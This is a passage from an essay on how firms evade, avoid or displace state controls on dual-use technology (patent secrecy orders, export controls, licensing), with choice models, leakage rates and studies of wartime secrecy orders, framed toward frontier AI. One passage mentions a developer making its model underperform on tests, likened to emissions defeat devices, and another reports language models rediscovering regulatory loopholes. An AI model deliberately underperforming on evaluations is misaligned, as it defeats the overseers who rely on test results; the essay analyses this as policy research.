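# How Firms Evade State Control of Dual-Use Technology, and What This Predicts for Frontier AI Agents

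## Dual-use technology and the three ways states control it

Dual-use technology has both civil and military (or otherwise dangerous) uses. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for export control is slightly broader, covering items that have civilian applications and also applications related to the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The Boeing 707, for example, was flown by airlines in the 1960s and 1970s, while Western air forces flew derivatives as transports, tankers and intelligence platforms. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) compares the 707 with a harder case, encryption. A tanker looks different from an airliner, but an encryption system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is indistinguishable from one good enough for a top-secret message.

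Armies want trucks, clothing and photocopiers as well as weapons. As Diffie and Landau point out, little international trade would survive a ban on selling everything an unfriendly army might want. States therefore use three narrower controls. A secrecy order stops an inventor from disclosing an invention and withholds the patent. An export control requires permission before goods, software, technical knowledge or access passes to foreign places or persons. Licensing forbids an activity, such as building or releasing a product, until the state approves it.

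Whichever instrument a state picks, it must define whom the rule binds by some fact, such as a factory's location, an engineer's citizenship, the company that signs the contract, a chip's speed, or the buyer's intended use. That fact is the rule's hook, and a firm can often change it. If a rule applies to goods that leave a country, a firm may make the goods somewhere else. If it applies above a technical threshold, a firm may design a product just below it. Firms can also lie about the hook, which is a crime, while the other responses may be legal.

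### Secrecy orders

A patent gives an inventor a temporary exclusive right in exchange for publishing how the invention works. That publication worries defence ministries. Congress first authorised wartime restrictions on it in the 1910s, the US government used them heavily in the Second World War, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made the power permanent.

Staff at the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen every new application for sensitive subject matter and pass the flagged ones to the defence agencies. Sensitive subjects include nuclear, aerospace, communications and encryption technology, according to the law firm explainer Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* (2017), every official who reads an application signs a dated acknowledgment. If the head of an agency concludes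 that publication would harm national security, the agency notifies the Commissioner of Patents, who must then order secrecy and withhold the patent under the statute.

Under USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* (2022), a chapter of the office's examination manual, the owner of an invention under a secrecy order may not disclose its subject matter in any form, and any other patent application that contains a significant part of it falls under the same order. The owner may not tell employees who did not already know, unless the order permits it. The permitted disclosures depend on the type of order. For unclassified technology with military or space uses, the usual order lets the owner file for patents in a list of allied countries. Owners who hold a security agreement with the Defense Department may share classified inventions as they would any other classified material. In the remaining cases, a general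 order forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, though it often comes with a permit that loosens this restriction.

In peacetime a secrecy order lasts one year, but the Commissioner must renew it each time the agency affirms that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the statute does not limit the number of renewals. During a war or a declared national emergency, the order stays in effect until some months after the war or emergency ends. The Federation of American Scientists (2017), a policy group that follows government secrecy, found that most orders are renewed year after year. According to Patent Office counts tabulated in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of fiscal 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. New orders rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in fiscal 2024. The Navy requested nearly half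 of the new orders in 2024, and agencies lifted only 40 old ones that year.

The same table lists no "John Doe" orders for fiscal 2024. The office uses this separate category for orders on private inventors whose work the government has no property interest in, so the jump does not appear to reflect a crackdown on them. The counts over the last four years were 29, 1, 25, and 0, which is erratic enough that record-keeping may explain part of the variation.

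An owner who objects can petition the Commissioner to lift the order, for instance by showing that the information is already public, and can appeal a refusal to the Secretary of Commerce within sixty days. The agency will sometimes agree to lift the order if the owner removes the sensitive passages and the rest still teaches a reader how to make the invention. Few owners try any of this. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about paperwork, estimated about five petitions a year to rescind an order and twenty to disclose the information or modify the order.

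If the owner breaks an order by publishing the invention or filing for a patent abroad without consent, the Commissioner may treat the invention as abandoned, and the owner then forfeits every claim against the government based on it. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalty* section, anyone who knowingly and wilfully discloses the invention also faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to two years in prison.

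The Act promises compensation both for the damage that secrecy causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The owner applies to the agency that asked for the order. If the two cannot settle in full, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just, and the owner may sue for the rest. But an inventor who may not show the invention to customers will have trouble proving what they would have paid. Sierra IP Law describes *Constant v. United States*, where the court accepted in 1980 that lost financing and lost licensing deals could support a claim, but awarded nothing after trial because the evidence of damages was speculative. The difficulty of proving damages is one of the things a firm weighs when deciding whether to patent at all.

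Under this Act, defence agencies see an invention because somebody filed for a patent on it in the United States. The Patent Office does not show them applications on inventions made abroad. Congress foresaw that inventors might avoid review by filing in another country first. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States therefore needs a licence to file for a foreign patent before filing at home or within six months afterwards. Anyone who files abroad in that period without a licence loses the right to an American patent, unless the omission was an error and the invention was not sensitive.

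### Export controls

The United States runs two export-control systems. The State Department controls munitions, and the Commerce Department controls dual-use items through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Diffie and Landau explain that a munitions seller needs an individually approved licence naming the product and the customer, and that officials may refuse the licence even if the buyer can easily get the same thing elsewhere. For dual-use goods, officials consider foreign availability, meaning whether suppliers not subject to the control could provide the same goods. Encryption was controlled as a munition until 1996, long after banks and software companies had come to depend on it.

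BIS (2024) advises industry that whether a firm needs a licence for a dual-use item depends on the item, the destination, the end use and the end user. A firm therefore begins by finding its product on the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods and software by technical characteristics and gives each entry a classification number. Items also include technology, which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use a thing, so a set of drawings can need a licence just as a machine can. The firm then checks the entry against the country of destination, and if the two together call for a licence, it applies to BIS and waits for a decision.

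States also control sales according to the buyer. BIS publishes lists of restricted parties, the best known being the Entity List, and a sale to a listed company can need a licence even when the same sale to an unlisted company in the same country would not. Listing companies by name is a weak control because a listed company may own others with different names. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed entities, meaning companies linked to them by ownership or control. It suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027.

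Export controls continue to apply to an item after its first shipment. Under BIS's *Reexport* rule, sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a new transaction with its own licence requirement, and the statute also covers a change of user or use inside a single foreign country. If a dealer in one country buys an American machine tool and resells it to a factory in another, the dealer needs any licence required for the factory's country. The older rules were limited to American technology. Altman and McGlone's *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* noted in 1996 that controls on American encryption did not restrict encryption that foreigners had developed themselves.

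An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. Under BIS's *Export* (2016) rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to the country where the foreign person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under BIS's *Release* rule, a release can be a conversation or an inspection of an item that reveals the technology. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the university's researchers, gives demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as examples. The deemed export rule does not cover citizens and green-card holders, but it does cover engineers on work visas, so a firm with international staff may need a licence to hold a design meeting in its own building.

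These rules are public and apply to everyone, but BIS can also tell a single firm, in an "is informed" letter, that particular transactions now need a licence. The letter specifies the items or activities covered, the policy BIS will apply to licence applications, and how to submit them. A recipient who goes ahead without a licence faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as for breaking a published rule, while a competitor who has received no letter is not bound by it. BIS also sends milder letters, for instance to warn a company that one of its customers has probably been passing goods on illegally. These create no new licence requirement, but if the company sells anyway without resolving the doubt, BIS will later treat that as an aggravating factor.

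Export control can thus be triggered by more things than the other two instruments: the border, the technical specification, the nationality of a person, the name of a buyer or the purpose of a sale. It still leaves gaps. For years the controls on advanced chips depended on where the chips went, so a Chinese company could rent time on chips in a third country's data centre. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November 2026 to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. According to the law firm alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

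### Licensing

The licences mentioned so far each permit one export. Licensing as a separate method of control is broader, because it covers what a firm does at home, whether for domestic customers or only for itself. The state can require approval at different stages. A company in the United States needs permission before it builds a nuclear reactor, while a drug company invents and manufactures a new medicine, and tests it under supervision, before it asks for approval to sell it.

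The point at which a state requires approval determines what the regulator can know and what the firm can keep. Before development, the regulator has nothing to test and must judge plans and predictions, but if it refuses, the dangerous technology is never built. Before release, the regulator can examine a finished product, but the firm already has it and may use it privately unless another rule forbids this. The first requirement applies to building the technology, often only above a certain size, and the second to selling or publishing it.

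When a legislature does not grant such powers, a state may regulate a related activity instead. After academics began publishing serious cryptography research in the 1970s, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, wanted legal control over it, similar to the "born classified" control that the Energy Department claimed over atomic secrets. The agency hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend restraints, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily submit papers for the agency's opinion. Diffie and Landau argue that the government then got much of what it wanted through export control, because American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to build a second, stronger version for the home market.

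### The same terms applied to AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by running a very large number of calculations over data. The computing power this takes is called compute and is often measured in total operations. Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. An AI agent is a system built on such a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company without releasing it.

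A state can control each of these in a different way. Compute comes from chips, which are physical goods in a particular building, and a rule can set a threshold for compute, measured in operations. Model weights are a file rather than a physical good. A licence requirement would cover internal deployment if it applied before training, but not if it applied only before release. Export controls can also apply to the people who use a model. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

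## What counts as evasion, avoidance and displacement

Once a state has tied a rule to a hook, firms can respond in many ways, and the everyday words for those responses overlap. We can distinguish most of the responses by asking whether the rule still applies to the firm and whether the activity the state wanted to control still happens. Suppose a state forbids the export of machine tools accurate to five micrometres or finer unless the maker has a licence. A toolmaker has at least seven options.

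| Response | What the toolmaker does | Does the rule still apply? | Does the controlled activity still happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Applies for a licence and exports only if it gets one | Yes | Only as far as the state permits |
| Over-compliance | Stops exporting coarser tools as well, in case an official measures accuracy differently | Yes | No, and some permitted trade stops too |
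| Avoidance | Exports a tool accurate to six micrometres | No | Something close to it does |
| Evasion | Exports the accurate tool with false papers | Yes | Yes |
| Relocation | Makes the accurate tool in a foreign factory | Depends on how far the rule reaches abroad | Yes, elsewhere |
| Market withdrawal | Gives up its foreign customers | Yes, but the firm has no exports left to license | No, unless another supplier steps in |
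| Bargaining | Offers to report every buyer in return for a looser limit | Yes, until the state changes it | Depends on the deal |

The legal status of relocation varies. A foreign factory may still need an American licence if it works from American drawings, but may not need one if it has its own designers. Firms can bargain while also using any of the other responses.

Displacement means that a controlled activity continues in another place, entity or form instead of stopping. A firm can cause displacement without breaking any law, even by withdrawing from a market if a foreign competitor takes over its customers.

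Other writers use these words differently. *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019), a UK government policy paper on offshore tax, treats evasion as always illegal and avoidance as bending the rules to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended. *AI regulation* (2025), by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, uses "evasion" to mean moving an activity to a country with looser rules while still hoping to sell in the original one. That is relocation in the table above, and it is often legal.

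Lawyers also use the term regulatory arbitrage, which the law professor Victor Fleischer defines as taking advantage of a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment (abstract in *Fleischer*, TaxProf Blog, 2010). Murray (2026) objects in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* that commentators now apply the term to almost any legal avoidance, which encourages a fatalist view that all regulation is futile.

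### Is lawful avoidance evasive at all?

One objection to grouping avoidance with evasion is that a firm that stays outside a rule has done nothing wrong. Legislators chose where to put the line, and people need to be able to rely on it. In *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi ex rel. Knox* (1930), Justice Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a wish to escape the law is immaterial, because the meaning of a line is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can" without crossing it.

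The company lost anyway. It had sold gasoline to shrimp packers at their own wharves in Biloxi, Mississippi, and the packers took it to fishermen in Louisiana. To escape a state tax of three or four cents a gallon, the company had the boats' masters sign papers describing each sale as a shipment to Louisiana, which would have made it interstate commerce. The Court found that the papers served no other purpose. The packers already had the gasoline and could do what they liked with it.

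*Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), a Second Circuit appeals court ruling on income tax, contains both the objection and a reply to it. A woman owned a company that held valuable shares in a second company. If her company had sold the shares and passed on the proceeds, it would have owed corporate tax and she would have owed a surtax on the dividend. So she created a third company, had the shares transferred to it, dissolved it three days later, and sold the shares herself, calling this a tax-free "reorganization". Judge Learned Hand agreed that anyone may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, and that each step had really taken place. But he wrote that the meaning of a sentence can be more than that of its words, "as a melody is more than the notes", and held that Congress had meant only reorganizations carried out for business reasons.

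An arrangement can fit the words of a rule and still defeat its purpose. This matters even more for dual-use technology than for tax, because an enemy's arms factory gains as much from a machine tool obtained through a clever corporate structure as from a smuggled one. "Evasive response" is therefore a useful term for avoidance and evasion together, provided that it implies nothing about guilt.

Courts that look to purpose will still miss some of these arrangements. The gasoline papers and the three-day company did nothing except save tax, but a foreign laboratory with its own engineers and customers does real work, so a judge would have trouble calling it a sham. The arrangements that displace the most activity are probably the hardest to dismiss as shams.

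Legislators and agencies can also forbid avoidance outright. BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, part of the US export rules, prohibits false statements and concealing material facts, and separately prohibits any action taken "with intent to evade" the rules. The US *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (2024), which block the property of people involved in corruption or serious human rights abuse, go further and ban any transaction that "evades or avoids" their prohibitions or has the purpose of doing so.

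But courts may read such clauses narrowly. In *United States v. Atilla* (2020), the Second Circuit upheld a banker's conviction but held that "evades or avoids" covers only conduct the law prohibits, not dealings for which the government may merely impose sanctions on a foreigner.

### Avoision and its three tiers

Legal scholars use the term "avoision" for conduct that falls between clearly lawful avoidance and clearly unlawful evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how firms might practise it under the European Union's AI Act. The paper counts behaviour as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, goes against its intent, and makes economic sense for the firm, for instance by saving compliance costs.

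They sort the behaviour into three tiers according to which part of the law the firm is trying to stay clear of:

- **Scope.** The firm arranges matters so that the law does not cover its activity at all. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.
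- **Exemptions.** The law covers this kind of activity, but the firm claims an exception. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules. In the AI Act, the main candidates are the exemptions for research and for open-source software.
- **Categories.** The firm accepts that the law applies but aims for a class with lighter duties. Chrysler designed a small 2001 car so that American regulators would treat it as a light truck, which faced less burdensome environmental requirements than a passenger car. The AI Act has similar boundaries, such as a threshold of 10^25 training operations above which a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk.

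The firm's remaining burden rises with each tier. A firm that succeeds at the scope tier has no duties under the law, one that gets an exemption is freed from all or some of them, and one that changes category still has duties, but lighter ones.

The taxonomy sorts cases well but does not measure how common they are. Yew and colleagues present their AI examples as hypotheses because the law was so new that they found little documented avoision and courts had not yet interpreted it. Some attempts would fail, and Yew and colleagues mention American patent cases in which defendants lost after claiming an exemption for experimental use while pursuing revenue.

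Yew and colleagues' test of intent is also hard to apply, because the AI Act is meant both to encourage innovation and to prevent harm. A company that publishes its model under an open licence may be doing what legislators hoped. Yew and colleagues object only when the company takes the exemption and gives little of value in return. They also compare a developer that makes its model underperform on tests with Volkswagen, whose cars had devices that lowered emissions during testing. Those devices were illegal, so they were evasion by the definitions used here and did not meet Yew and colleagues' own first criterion for avoision.

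### Three thought experiments

A company wants to open a laboratory abroad, tells the regulator beforehand and receives approval. If it needed the approval, the rule still applied and the company complied with it, even though the work has moved. If officials approved only because the laboratory would use no controlled technology, the company has put the work outside the rule, which is avoidance. Either way, some displacement has occurred if the state wanted to keep the work at home. If the state wanted to know who receives the technology, perhaps none has, because the regulator knows where the work went. The Australian subsidiary of the encryption company RSA is a real example.

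Suppose a firm cuts a product's performance to just under a limit. This is avoidance, because the rule no longer applies. Whether the firm has also defeated the rule depends on what buyers can do with the product, which the specification alone does not show. If products become dangerous only above the limit, the firm has stopped selling dangerous products, as the state wanted. If the limit is a rough stand-in for danger, and buyers can do nearly the same things with the slower version, the controlled activity continues in another form. Reduced-performance chips raise this question.

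A firm that stops publishing is the hardest of the three to classify, because states control publication for different reasons. If officials want to keep a discovery from foreign armies, a firm that keeps quiet about work under a secrecy order is complying, and one that also keeps quiet about harmless work, because it cannot tell what is restricted, is over-complying. But a firm that also stops applying for patents avoids the defence agencies' review, and so keeps the invention from its own government too. This avoidance is lawful because no rule requires the firm to apply, and development that officials might have wanted to know about continues.

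### How a firm chooses

A simple model compares a firm's options by their gain relative to compliance. Complying costs the firm C, including lost sales. Restructuring so that the rule does not apply costs R, including lawyers, new premises or a weaker product, so it gains the firm C − R. Breaking the rule gains the firm G, but with probability p the authorities detect the violation and impose a penalty F, so the expected gain is G − pF. If the only benefit of breaking the rule is saving the cost of compliance, G equals C.

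In an invented example, compliance costs $10 million, restructuring costs $6 million, the penalty is $40 million, and the chance of detection is 20 percent. Compared with complying, restructuring saves the firm 10 − 6 = $4 million, and breaking the rule saves it 10 − 0.2 × 40 = $2 million on average. The table shows the effects of different policy changes.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Value of restructuring | Value of breaking the rule | What the firm does |
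|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | +4 | +2 | Restructures |
| New clause against avoidance | −2 | +2 | Breaks the rule |
| The same clause, and detection rises to 30 percent | −2 | −2 | Complies |
| No new clause, but compliance costs only 5 | −1 | −3 | Complies |

The clause against avoidance makes restructuring risky. If a court has a 15 percent chance of treating the new structure as a breach, with the same penalty of 40, restructuring costs 6 + 0.15 × 40 = 12 instead of 6. On these numbers, a state that closes a loophole without improving detection moves the firm from lawful avoidance to breaking the rule. If compliance becomes cheap enough, the firm complies without any extra enforcement. If the activity earns the firm only 5 at the starting point, less than the cost of any of the three options, the firm withdraws from it.

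The cost of compliance and the size of the fines help to explain the appeal of avoision. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing some AI systems into compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, while fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. Even if the fine were only €3.5 million, its expected cost would exceed a saving of €400,000 if the chance of detection were above about 11 percent. Firms thus have reason to avoid as many of the Act's duties as they can while keeping to its letter.

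American export law also threatens individuals. Under the BIS rules, a wilful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for a person, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from exporting controlled items, which may cost it far more than a fine. A firm that reports its own violation before the government learns of it can expect some leniency, though BIS does not guarantee it. The model treats the firm as one decision-maker, but the manager who signs the false form risks prison while the shareholders receive most of the gain.

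The model also leaves out reasons other than money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) examines why firms do not exploit gaps in regulation more often, given the benefits. It lists the constraints Fleischer identified: legal, professional, ethical and political ones, and the transaction costs of restructuring. Some of these can be added to R. For example, a law firm may refuse to approve a structure, or legislators may retaliate with a harsher rule. Finding loopholes may also be getting easier. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models in simulated regulatory settings, and the models rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that authorities had historically closed.

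### The leakage rate

The choice model describes one firm, but a state judging a control needs to know how it changed the activity as a whole. The leakage rate measures this as the increase in the activity elsewhere divided by the decrease that the control caused where it applies. If a control makes an activity fall by 100 units at home and rise by 40 units abroad, the leakage rate is 40 percent and the world total falls by 60 units. A regulator who looked only at home would think the total had fallen by 100.

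Only changes that the control caused should count. Suppose that activity falls by 100 units at home and rises by 40 abroad, but would have risen by 15 abroad anyway. The control then caused only 25 of the 40, and the displacement rate is 25 percent. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the control, for example from earlier trends or from similar countries without the rule. Concealment also distorts the rate. If firms secretly continue 10 of the 100 units at home, the true decrease is 90, and the rate is about 44 percent if the control caused the whole increase of 40 abroad.

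The rate can exceed 100 percent if the activity grows more abroad than it shrinks at home. It can also be negative, for instance if foreign laboratories depended on supplies from the controlled country and had to cut back too. The rate counts every unit equally, though officials may worry much less about forty units that move to a close ally than about ten that move to a rival.

### The regulator's next move

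States respond to displacement, and firms can anticipate the response. Lancieri and colleagues describe this as a three-step game that the players may repeat.

1. A government decides whether to regulate a technology. If it does, it usually starts with conduct inside its own borders, where it has staff and police and can detect violations more cheaply.
2. Firms comply, move the activity abroad while still supplying the home market, or withdraw from that market.
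3. The government tolerates the relocation or extends its rules to conduct abroad.

The game can end in four ways within one country. The government may choose not to regulate, perhaps because policing relocation would cost more than it is worth. Firms may comply, either because moving is expensive or because they expect the government to follow them. Some firms may comply while others escape, and the government puts up with it. Or firms may leave the market.

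Whether a firm can escape a state's rules by moving abroad depends partly on its product. A carmaker that moves its factory abroad still has to bring its cars through customs, where the state can seize them. Services delivered over the internet are harder to stop. Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law. Because the scanning took place outside the EU, Google avoided European copyright liability for it, and Europeans could still use the service.

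Lancieri and colleagues give the extension of American warrants to data held abroad as an example of the third step. After an appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. The Act requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. In the terms of the choice model, companies could no longer avoid a warrant by restructuring, in this case by moving servers abroad.

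Lancieri and colleagues think the threat of this step partly explains why relocation to escape rules seems relatively rare even among digital firms, though they give no count of relocations. In a shorter summary of the article, they also write that some companies often comply while others evade, so the game is better read as showing which outcomes are possible than as predicting how often each occurs.

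Governments do not always extend their rules abroad, because other countries have their own interests. A company that relocates can share its gains with the host country through jobs and exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules loose. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland's appeal to technology firms within the EU as an example. If many countries apply their rules abroad at once, firms face conflicting duties that they cannot escape by moving. Some then build separate versions of their products for each market, and others leave some markets.

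Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to remain fragmented, with occasional cooperation among allies, because governments consider AI too important to let another country set the rules. The EU AI Act can already bind foreign providers whose systems affect the EU market. Apple and Meta responded by withholding some AI models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation.

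## Keeping inventions as trade secrets instead of patenting them

A firm can lawfully avoid a secrecy order by not filing for a patent. Trade-secret substitution means protecting an invention by keeping it inside the firm instead of patenting or publishing it. A chemical company can use a new process in its own plants for decades, much as an AI developer can use a model it has never released.

Firms often prefer secrecy to patents even when no government secrecy order threatens them. In a 1994 survey of nearly 1,500 American manufacturing laboratories by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, research managers reported that secrecy had effectively protected about half of their product innovations and half of their process innovations. Patents had effectively protected about a third of product innovations and a quarter of process innovations. In an earlier survey, which Levin and colleagues published in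 1987, managers rated patents above secrecy for products and below it for processes. Processes are easier to keep secret because they stay in the factory, while buyers can take products apart.

A trade secret gives no protection against a rival who independently discovers the same thing and may even patent it. In 2011 Congress reduced that danger by widening the legal defence for firms that were already using an invention when someone else patented it. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, count this among recent changes that have made secrecy more attractive.

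### What a secrecy order takes away

A firm whose patent application is rejected can still sell its product, but a secrecy order usually ends sales too, because the firm may not show customers the invention without permission. Compensation seldom makes up for the lost sales. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) quotes a 1980 House committee report that called the inventor's right to compensation "more illusory than real". Sierra IP Law reports that a federal appeals court held in *Hornback v. United States* (1994) that the Invention Secrecy Act's own procedure is the only remedy, so the owner cannot sue for a taking of property instead.

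Suppose an invention is worth 10 to a firm if patented and 8 if kept as a trade secret, and a secrecy order would leave the firm with nothing. If the chance of an order is q, filing is worth 10 × (1 − q), so the firm does better not to file once q exceeds 20 percent. If the firm could still earn 5 under the order, for example by selling to the army, filing is worth 10 − 5q and the threshold rises to 40 percent.

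In ordinary times q, the chance that a patent application receives a secrecy order, is tiny. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) counts 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. In *Your patent sucks* (2026), the patent attorney Hansen says that he has never seen one in more than 25 years of practice. Orders are more likely in sensitive fields, but an inventor may not know which fields those are, because the current list of subjects that trigger a review is classified. Nestor notes that the 1971 list, which the government released, included inflatable boats and solar generators.

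During the Second World War, the Patent Office ordered secrecy on roughly one application in 25. In cryptography, the yearly share peaked at 71 percent. If the reasoning above is right, firms should have moved away from patents during the war, especially those that could not sell to the government.

### The Second World War programme

In July 1940, Congress revived an older wartime power to order that inventions be kept secret. Patent examiners sent anything related to national defence to a special office, where staff from four agencies reviewed it. A recommendation from any one agency was enough for an order, and the inventor received a standard letter that offered no appeal. The 1940 law did not cover inventions that had already been filed abroad, so a year later Congress required consent for every foreign filing. One order left National Cash Register facing conflicting demands, because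 the British authorities threatened to take away its British patent rights unless it pursued an application there, which the order forbade.

The office issued about 11,200 orders. On November 30, 1945, it lifted nearly all of them, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear inventions. Gross found 8,475 of the applications in the archives of the reviewing agencies and compared what the affected firms patented before and after the war. He left out the Manhattan Project, whose patents stayed secret.

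The obvious method would be to compare each firm's patenting before and after its first order. Gross rejected it because patents come in bursts, and a firm that receives an order has by definition just filed. He measured exposure instead, as the share of a firm's applications in a technology field between 1940 and 1945 that came under secrecy orders. A firm that filed ten radio applications and received four orders would have an exposure of 0.4 in radio. He then estimated

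Y(i,t) = β(t) × S(i) + a(i) + d(t) + error

where i is a firm in one field and t is a five-year period. Y is 1 if the firm filed at least one patent in that field in that period and 0 if it filed none, and S is the exposure. The terms a and d absorb lasting differences between firms and changes common to all firms, which leaves β to measure how much more the heavily exposed firms changed than the lightly exposed ones. His main sample covers only firms that had patented in the field before 1940 and received at least one order in it, because firms with no orders may have been doing quite different work.

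The table gives β in percentage points, relative to 1930–34. Each figure is the estimated effect of moving from no exposure to complete exposure.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Outside the wartime research effort | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Wartime research contractors | +12* | +9* | +3* |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22* | −18* | −18* |

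*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

A firm with half of its applications in a field under secrecy was about 15 percentage points less likely to patent there in the early 1950s than a firm with hardly any. The effect came mainly from the firms with the highest exposure. Across all firms, patenting did not differ significantly with exposure in 1935–39, before the programme began, which suggests that the orders caused the later decline. The evidence is weaker for small firms, because their estimate for 1935–39 was already −27, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

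Some firms stopped patenting in every field, at least for a time. In 1951–55, complete exposure lowered the chance that a firm patented anything by 36 percentage points. The drop was 85 points for firms whose pre-war patents were all in one area and 37 points for the rest, which had other fields to turn to.

Contractors for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran the government's wartime research, show no such decline. Gross attributes this to their having a government customer. They could still earn from a secret invention, and they could ask permission to share it with military suppliers. NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019) reports that the government granted that permission sometimes, if not often. A firm outside the effort lost the patent and the market and had no other buyer. This fits the higher threshold in the example above,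 but the government did not choose its contractors at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

Gross studied commercial use at Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer and the one with the most secrecy orders. He searched five of its product catalogues for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. Du Pont may have withheld its own products, or been unable to buy or license other firms' inventions. Either would be an effect of the orders, but the evidence comes from only one company.

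Gross also used patent citations to test whether secrecy kept other inventors from building on the hidden work. The agencies had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so he compared secret patents with one another rather than with other patents. An application from 1940 could stay hidden for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. Outside the research effort, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the ordinary difference between the two years. The Patent Office did not print citations until 1947, so some early follow-on work is missing, but Gross got similar results by tracing new technical words through later patent titles. The difference appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work only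 temporarily.

The orders probably kept technology from becoming public. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents from 1945, while words from patents that the agencies had reviewed and cleared did not. But other wartime security rules were ending at the same time, which may explain some of the increase.

### Hidden invention, less invention or a change of field

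Patenting could fall because firms switched to trade secrets, cut their research, or moved their engineers to a safer subject. Patent records cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they do not include inventions for which nobody sought a patent.

Gross leans towards the view that firms cut research rather than switching from patents to trade secrecy. Earlier work had found that large firms respond more than small ones when the law makes trade secrecy more attractive. He argues that if his firms had switched to secrecy, the large ones should have reacted most, but the small ones did. The argument is reasonable but indirect. Small firms were also less likely to have a second line of business, so they had more reason to react, whether by cutting research or by turning to secrecy. The evidence that diversified firms kept patenting suggests that some of them changed fields.

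It is equally unclear why the effect persisted to 1960. A temporary secrecy order might have lasting effects, because a firm that has dismissed its radio engineers cannot easily rebuild the group. But Congress also made the secrecy power permanent in the early 1950s, so firms may have avoided sensitive fields because the risk of new orders remained.

Officials and companies expected secrecy orders to lead some firms to keep inventions as trade secrets instead of patenting them. At a meeting in August 1945, agency representatives worried that a peacetime secrecy programme would lead inventors to hide their work. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to economically significant inventions, and industry groups answered that this would discourage research or push it out of the patent system. These are predictions from people with an interest in the outcome,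 and nobody has counted the inventions that firms withheld for this reason.

### Orders under the 1951 Act

De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied the permanent programme that followed. They identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government later lifted. Other inventors cannot cite a patent while it is secret, so they examined the older patents that the secret ones had built on.

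When a secrecy order hides an invention, engineers elsewhere cannot build on it, so the line of work that led to it should grow more slowly than a similar line in which nothing became secret. De Rassenfosse and colleagues tested this by comparing 505 patents that had led to inventions later placed under secrecy orders with 1,244 others from the same technology class and year that had received the same number of citations up to the date of the order. They used only orders that had lasted at least three years.

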